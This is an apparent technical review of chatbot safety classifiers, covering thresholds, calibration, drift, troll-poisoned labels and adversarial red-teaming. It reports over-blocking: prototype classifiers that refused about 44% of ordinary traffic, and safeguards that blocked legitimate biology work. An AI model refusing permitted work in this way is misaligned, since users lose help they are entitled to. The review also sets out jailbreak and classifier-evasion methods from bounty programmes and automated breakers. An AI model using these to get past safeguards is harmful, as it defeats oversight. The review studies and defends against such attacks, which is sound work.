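| RoBERTa, abuse sent to chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
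| RoBERTa, six older datasets together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

Classifiers trained on social media probably missed so much because chatbot users ask for insults, often politely, rather than posting them as people do on social media. Training on all six older datasets together still gave a lower F1 than training on the chatbot abuse alone. The two commercial services did badly partly because of their recommended thresholds. Lin and colleagues found that higher scores generally meant a higher chance of toxicity, but no threshold separated toxic messages from harmless ones well.

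*Bielik Guard* reports a 2026 test on 3,000 prompts picked at random from Polish users' conversations with chatbots. Annotators checked every prompt that at least one classifier flagged and judged each classifier by its own list of harms.

| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, 0.1 billion parameters | 2.8% | 77.7% | 6 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard, 0.1 billion | 6.9% | 31.6% | 47 |
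| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 10.8% | 13.6% | 93 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 19.4% | 11.4% | 172 |

Qwen3Guard raised about 515 false alarms and made 66 correct flags. The comparison favours Bielik Guard, whose developers trained it partly on Polish chatbot prompts and designed it to avoid false alarms. Nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier let through, so the test can't show which classifier missed the most. But if an operator had installed Llama Guard 3 for Polish users at its default threshold, six in seven flags would have been wrong.

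A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold for one version of their conversation monitor on CoSafe, the dataset in which attacks and comparison conversations differed in length. That version then flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. Their neural network, with thresholds set on a dataset they built to avoid such flaws, still flagged 12% to 20% of about 1,000 harmless conversations.

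### When unsafe messages are rare

Even if a classifier made errors at the same rates on live traffic as in testing, its precision would fall, because unsafe messages are rarer. Dinan and colleagues' final single-message classifier had 71% precision and 86% recall on Wikipedia comments, about 10% of which are offensive. With π as the base rate, those figures imply a false-positive rate of:

recall × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

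This comes to 0.861 × 0.111 × 0.402, or about 3.8%. The precision at any other base rate is then:

recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 messages.

| Base rate | Unsafe messages | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,607 | 3,456 | 71% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 861 | 3,802 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 86 | 3,836 | 2% |

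At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 45 harmless flagged messages for every unsafe one. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 3.8% to under 0.09% without losing recall.

Base rates this low are normal for individual harms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04% of the user prompts sampled by OpenAI researchers involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

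### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being unsafe. Letting it through costs *p* × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when *p* is above:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) applies this rule with a threshold of 0.167, which is right if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Operators can rarely put a number on harm itself, but they need only this ratio, which depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If another model answers flagged messages, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low. The threshold should also be low if a single miss would be very serious, as in Redwood Research's work on violent fiction.

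The same rule helps an operator decide which messages people should review. Reviewers are more useful on messages with a probability close to the threshold than on those near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. If the threshold is 0.167, a message at 0.5 is well above it and the system already flags it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* found that choosing messages near 0.5 for review was worse than choosing at random.

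Costs also determine which classifier is best. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares models by their expected cost per message, where λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Dinan and colleagues' three rounds of attacks lowered the miss rate on Wikipedia comments from 18.5% to 13.9% but raised the false-positive rate from about 1.6% to 3.8%. By this formula, the final version of the classifier is the better choice at a base rate of 10% if a miss is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad. That calculation covers only ordinary comments, and an operator who expects attempts to evade the filter has more reason to choose the final version. *Safety-Flag* found a similar pattern among language models used as moderators. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest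 weighted error in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did better when harmful messages were rare.

### Working within a limit on false alarms

An operator who can't estimate costs can set the threshold by how many false alarms users or reviewers will tolerate. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared models this way in *Iris Content Guard*. Their classifier of the same name, from Reflection AI, scores each message in 14 harm categories without writing any text. On user requests, its F1 was 88.8%, compared with 88.5% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But when the researchers set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

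A model that reasons before it answers tends to give its verdict with near certainty, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Raising the threshold then removes correct flags along with false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a guard model for images and text with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

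The *Iris Content Guard* benchmark is the developers' own, which may favour their model. A 5% limit on the false-positive rate is also high for live traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier with 78.6% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 14%. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to treat the default threshold as a starting point and to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

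*FlexGuard* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold for a classifier that scores risk from 0 to 100. The operator can use preset thresholds of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose enforcement. With a small labelled sample, the operator can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1. That works only if the sample has about the same base rate as the traffic, since F1 changes with the base rate.

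The first version of Bielik Guard's smaller model flagged talk of crime too readily, so its developers corrected the threshold for that category. Precision on real prompts rose from 67.3% to 77.7%, but recall on a separate set of harmful prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

### Calibration

The cost rule needs true probabilities, and a classifier's scores may be something else. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the messages that it labels with 90% confidence, it should label 90% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts messages into bins by the classifier's confidence and calculates:

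ECE = sum over bins of (share of messages in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a classifier is 95% confident about every message but right about only 80%, its ECE is 15%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on user messages, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, from MD-Judge. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. A good F1 didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts disguised by jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

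A common remedy is temperature scaling. The developer divides the classifier's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer picks the temperature, *T*, that best fits a labelled sample. A *T* of 2 turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.88. Scaling doesn't change how the messages rank, so the classifier gets no better at telling safe from unsafe, but the operator can interpret the scores. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for replies, while contextual calibration worked better for user messages. Contextual calibration corrects a model's general lean towards one answer and needs no labelled sample.

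A classifier calibrated on a test set can also be miscalibrated on live traffic because the base rate differs. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data that is 10% unsafe, and it gives a message a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. If only 1% of live messages are unsafe and the data is otherwise similar, the true probability is about 0.08. An operator who applies the cost rule to the uncorrected score will flag far too many messages.

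### Measuring over-blocking

XSTest is the standard test for over-blocking. According to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts contain words that sound dangerous. The test measures the share of safe prompts that a chatbot refuses or a classifier flags. The unsafe prompts help identify programs that do well on the safe ones only because they never refuse or flag anything.

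XSTest is too small to confirm the very low false-positive rates that live traffic requires. If a classifier flags none of the 250 safe prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate still extends to 1.5%. If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier with a 1.5% false-positive rate would flag more safe messages than harmful ones. The safe prompts are also deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on XSTest overstates how often ordinary users get blocked.

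An operator needs a second measurement, on a random sample of live messages. The Polish test is a good example to follow because its annotators checked what the classifiers had flagged among ordinary prompts. Neither kind of test can replace the other. The smallest Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on these ordinary prompts was almost four times the streaming version's rate on deliberately difficult replies. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a good benchmark score in a new language.

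### OpenAI's 2022 moderation system

Markov and colleagues describe a classifier OpenAI built for its own traffic. It is a GPT model with eight small output networks. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three cover severe forms such as threats of violence against a group. Models trained on public datasets had done badly on OpenAI's traffic, where messages were usually much longer than in those datasets.

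The main difficulty was finding enough examples of rare harms. The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the messages that people label next. They masked personal information in a large random sample of traffic, scored the messages and selected three kinds for labelling:

- random messages, which keep some of the data representative
- messages with a high score for some category, which are probably unsafe
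- messages with a score near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain

The researchers ran three rounds of this process in an experiment. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 messages, and they labelled about 2,000 of them and added these to the training data. Of the messages chosen at random, 3.4% were undesired, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. For self-harm, the shares were 0.09% and 1.85%, or about 2 and 37 messages in 2,000. Active learning misses harmful messages that the classifier is confident are safe, so only random selection can find them.

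Auditors also checked the annotators' labels. When nearly every message is safe, the rate of agreement between annotators and auditors is as misleading as plain accuracy. For each category, the auditors therefore looked at ten messages that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, then calculated the annotators' F1. The researchers also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model label the other half. They audited a sample of the messages where model and annotator disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of those messages.

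For harms with almost no examples, the researchers had GPT-3 write some. One prompt asked for a teenager's forum post about a friend's self-harm, with randomly varied details. They also filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. As with HaloGuard's paired prompts, only one version is harmful.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's own traffic.

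| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled messages from traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Synthetic data helped with hate, but labelled traffic helped much more with both harms. Large amounts of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

To look for overfitting, the researchers kept deleting words from training examples while the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, but others were full stops or harmless phrases. The classifier had learned to treat "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Staff who attacked the classifier by hand found that it also gave high hate scores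 to text with a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. The researchers added synthetic examples and changed the mix of data to correct these faults.

### What replaced it

In September 2024 OpenAI released a successor based on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a model that also reads images, covers advice on committing crimes and gives calibrated scores. It improved on the previous model by 42% on the company's test of 40 languages. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the company built the training data much as it did in 2022, with de-identified traffic, active learning, expert labels and synthetic text. The document also gives results on a public test set that OpenAI released with the 2022 system.

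| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |

(Area under the precision-recall curve.)

The newer model is much better on violence and harassment but no better on hate or sexual content. OpenAI may have changed its definitions in the meantime, which would affect the comparison.

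In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not to block messages automatically. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses something harmful. OpenAI also warns that thresholds may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model, so an operator's thresholds can become unsuitable even if the traffic stays the same.

OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner, the model that reads a written policy, in its own products. The company often starts with a strict policy when it launches a model, then relaxes it as staff learn what users actually do.

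### Users who give wrong labels

Users' judgments are a cheap source of labels. Visitors to Bielik Guard's public site, for example, can rate its decisions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But some users will give wrong ratings, by mistake or on purpose.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated this problem in a benchmark called SafetyMix. They took labelled messages from the 2019 build-break-fix study and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The trained classifier had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls, which made about 40% of all labels wrong.

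The most effective remedy filtered the data by both user and message:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others.
2. Have that classifier label the part it hasn't seen, and compare its labels with the users'.
3. If a user disagrees with the classifier too often, remove all of that user's messages.
4. For the remaining users, remove only the messages on which they disagree with the classifier.
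5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The table gives error rates when half the users are of the type named.

| Filter | Trolls who flip labels | Users who send only unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 23% | 38% |
| By user and message | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter brought the error rate close to the best possible result against ordinary trolls. One odd label could be an honest mistake or a classifier error, but a user with eight odd labels out of ten is probably a troll. The filter removed 83% of the wrong labels, although nearly half of what it removed was correctly labelled. Losing those correct labels does little harm when trolls are common, but filtering raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when there were no trolls.

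The filter made results worse against users who sent only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. With these users, the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. One likely reason for the worse results is that the classifiers in step 1 learned to label such text as safe. Their predictions would then conflict with the labels of helpers who had correctly marked other messages as unsafe, and the filter would remove those labels, which were the most important ones to keep.

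These results come from training sets of only 200 messages, so a developer with more data might see less damage. Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the sampled user messages to be of poor quality, including ones that were off topic or made no sense. Of the poor-quality messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the whole sample. In a test on 527 messages from these conversations, the researchers identified bad messages better when they also considered the user's other messages. The users hadn't labelled anything, so this test didn't measure how often real people give false labels.

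### Detecting drift and retraining

Attacks and users' behaviour both change after release, a process called drift. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured its effect with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

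Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for that week's messages largely solved the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label everything. In 2020, however, Xu and colleagues found that self-labelling made their classifier worse on adversarial messages. It worked for Piet and colleagues because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's attacks resembled ones the detector had already trained on. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to fool the detector. An attacker who was trying to could exploit self-labelling, because every missed attack enters the training data as a safe message.

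To catch entirely new attacks, the researchers added a test that separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions and checks whether the chatbot answers them. The test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, worse than the retrained detector. But it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed, so it could alert staff to new methods.

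An operator who relies on the number of flagged messages to decide when to retrain can miss new attacks, because those that get past the classifier are never flagged. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes several monitors that detect changes such as a rise in coded insults or uncertain verdicts, even when overall traffic looks much the same. If a monitor raises an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on selected difficult cases.

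Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train two small probes on the classifier's hidden states to estimate its mistakes directly. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. A running total rises when doubtful verdicts become more common than in normal traffic, and triggers an alarm at a set level. The operator then has a fresh sample labelled and retrains the probes, which can also reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. The operator retrains the classifier itself only as a last resort.

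The researchers tested this on Llama Guard 3 by adding messages from ten categories of harm that the probes hadn't trained on. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, and retraining the probes was enough in 79 of them. But by the time the alarm went off, the new messages made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and a real campaign could do a lot of damage at a hundredth of that volume. The changes were also simulated, and a language model supplied the labels that the system learned from.

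Privacy limits how well anyone outside a large company can study these problems. Piet and colleagues say the most accurate test would use providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions rule this out, so they had to combine public chats with jailbreaks from public collections. Markov and colleagues couldn't release their test set of real traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders can check OpenAI's classifier only on public text. Lin and colleagues could publish ToxicChat because users of the Vicuna demo had been told that their conversations might be shared. Even so, they labelled the messages themselves instead of sending them to crowdworkers, and removed the personal details they found.

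Privacy also constrains the companies that have the data. If a developer removes everything that identifies users, nobody can tell which messages came from the same person, so the developer can't filter by user. Replacing each name with a random code would keep each person's messages linked. But the more messages a reviewer can connect to one person, the easier it is to work out who that person is.

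## Classifiers for harms where one miss is serious

An operator filtering insults might decide that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and set the threshold to match. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio could be thousands to one or higher, and nobody can estimate it well. Developers who guard against such harms therefore aim for no serious failures, then work out how many false alarms they can accept.

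*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one in which a system has an ordinary task, which developers measure by average performance, and a kind of failure that must never happen after release. The researchers assumed that people can recognize such a failure if they examine an output closely. But people can examine only tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the system may produce hundreds of millions in use.

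### Filtering injuries out of stories

The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated the next one. A classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any new sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character, and the language model generated another after each rejection.

Ziegler and colleagues name the 2019 build-break-fix study as the closest to their approach. They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then ran three rounds with a different attack in each:

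- In the manual attack, contractors wrote snippets in a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury.
- In the paraphrase attack, GPT-3 reworded the manual examples, and the researchers kept only versions that the classifier accepted.
- In the tool-assisted attack, software highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. It also suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

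Labellers then found an injury in 46% of the manual training examples, 62% of the tool-assisted ones and only 21% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases probably had the lowest rate because rewording sometimes removes the injury, and keeping only the versions that the classifier accepts favours those cases.

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that left the stories about as good as before. People compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a preference of 50% means equal quality, and the researchers required the lower end of the preference's 95% interval to stay above 48%. They then tested each version on 100,033 snippets not selected for violence, 2,447 of which contained an injury.

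| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 0.0017 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual attacks | 0.0021 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases too | 0.0017 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks too | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The low threshold explains the low miss rate, since the first version did equally well before any attacks. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.0018 would be right if a miss were about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. More than nine in ten of the rejected snippets were harmless. Rejecting them did almost no harm here because the language model could write another sentence, but a chatbot can't replace a nurse's question about an overdose with a different one. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether such strict thresholds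 would work for open-ended tasks.

At a rate of two misses per 100,000 snippets, a system that screened 100 million would let through about 2,000 injuries.

### Time to break as a measure

The test on 100,033 random snippets, each labelled by people at least twice, was too imprecise to rank the four classifiers. For 2 misses out of 2,447, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The researchers therefore also measured how long contractors took to find a failure.

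| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Time to break is still useful when failures are too rare to count in a random sample. It also estimates how much effort an attacker needs, which a miss rate doesn't. Three rounds of attack and retraining roughly doubled the classifier's time to break but made no visible difference on ordinary snippets.

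Time to break depends on the attackers and their tools. The tool alone cut the time by 35% to 41%, so a better tool could cancel the gain from retraining. Comparisons are fair only if similar people attack each version, and in their main test Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to a classifier each day without telling them which it was. The measure also covers only the first discovery, and once someone publishes a working method, the next person may need no time.

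Breakers who needed 26 minutes to find a failure still found one. Failures remained partly because the classifier was small and misinterpreted some text, and partly because the contractors tried only some of the possible attacks and tended to submit borderline cases. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found examples with more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. Attacks on the final version also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its weaknesses had been there from the start.

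### Written rules for weapons

A story filter fails if it lets one injury through, but someone trying to build a weapon usually needs correct answers to many questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably draw detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The Anthropic researchers argue that a method that works only occasionally is much less useful, because a non-expert can't tell which answers are wrong.

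They illustrate this with a project of *N* steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all of them is:

0.6^N

For ten steps, that is 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An expert who lacks only one step also has a much better chance than the calculation implies.

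The method begins with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The researchers then build the classifiers as follows:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
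2. Other steps translate and paraphrase this text or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers add harmless requests to reduce false alarms, then train an input classifier and an output classifier.

To cover a new harm, they change the constitution and generate new data.

The output classifier predicts, at each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. One high score therefore decides the outcome, so training should penalize the highest score in a harmless reply. But doing this from the start makes training unstable, and the researchers introduce it gradually:

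training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The breakers had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The programme paid up to $15,000 for a full set of answers and $95,000 in total.

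None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers found that many high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impossible to deploy. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons, with more kinds of permitted content and new thresholds. Machine-made jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. They added 23.7%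 to the cost of running the chatbot. An improved version for the original, wider set of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% on live traffic.

Anthropic also held a public challenge in February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

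The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, it could have retrained them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Cutting the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in further bounty programmes. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows compute relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

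| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two cheaper designs save money by running a large classifier on only part of the traffic:

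cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

In the two-stage design, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of exchanges. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. In the last design, the first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations. For a 27-billion-parameter chatbot, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Since the probe uses close to no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, the total falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the two-stage design's total.

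The last design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, if the older design adds about as much as the 2025 version did (23.7%).

Training the probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position *t* by:

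weight = e^(z_t/τ) / sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions

Here *z* is the averaged raw score, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe can then give the opening a low score with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

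The probe and the text classifier did better together than either did alone. The probe uses activations and the classifier uses text, and their outputs on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

Breakers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak. They found four universal jailbreaks in the older design, which took 27 hours on average, and one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

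These counts are too small to show that the last design is the most robust. If it were only as good as the older one, breakers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different chatbots under different bounty terms. The evidence that the last design costs less to run is much stronger. Refusals fell by less than the 2025 paper's figure of 0.38% suggests, because the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic in the later comparison.

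### What has changed since 2019

| | 2019 study | Redwood Research | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks | Crowdworkers | Contractors with software tools, and GPT-3 | Bounty hunters, and language models |
| What they attack | The classifier | The classifier | A chatbot with classifiers around it |
| What counts as success | An offensive message marked safe | An injury scored below 0.05 | Detailed answers to a set of questions |
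| What the fix consists of | Retraining on successful attacks | Retraining on labelled attacks | New rules, new synthetic data or a new design |

Attacking the whole system is harder, because the attacker has to get past the classifiers and still receive a useful answer, and disguising a request often makes the chatbot's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of them correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two kinds of disguise. A classifier that forces attackers to disguise their requests heavily therefore offers some protection even when it misses an attack, although the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

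The "fix it" step has changed too. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues kept the same kind of classifier and trained it on more examples. Anthropic's researchers also changed the classifier's input, so that it judges each reply together with the request. Language models now write many of the attacks in the training data, and the bounty programmes are mainly used to test the trained classifier.

### Classifiers in current frontier models

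Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, and organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for access to it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in those two fields (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Public access to the model therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. Less capable models also have safeguards. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

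Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes the cybersecurity safeguards in more detail. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI's two-stage system for biology also starts with a topic filter, while the first stage in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens for jailbreaks. To train the Fable classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and repeatedly added attacks from its own automated breakers. This resembles the 2019 cycle, with models in place of crowdworkers.

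On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that these classifiers flag. The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does, although an attacker who evades the classifiers would get more help.

The company rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. It has found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 and calls getting past the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Some attacks have succeeded, at least in part, against each generation of these classifiers.

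Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which it did for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic decided that all of them were help that its policy allows. That may be right, but Anthropic was judging by its own policy, and someone with a stricter definition of harm might count some of the 11 as failures. The test also took less than a twentieth of the hours that breakers spent on *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

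Hours of human effort may soon be a poor measure of a classifier's resistance to attack. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated breaker with the bounty programmes that the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The automated breaker beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A classifier that withstands human attacks for 30 hours may therefore fail much sooner against an attacker with a comparable system. Developers can also use automated breakers to find and fix weaknesses quickly before release.

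Wide safety margins also inconvenience legitimate users. *Claude Opus 5* (Mowshowitz) reports that safety classifiers were triggered in 42% of one benchmark with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5, with little change in resistance to attack. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Most of the difference should appear in everyday questions about health and education. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the safeguards still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

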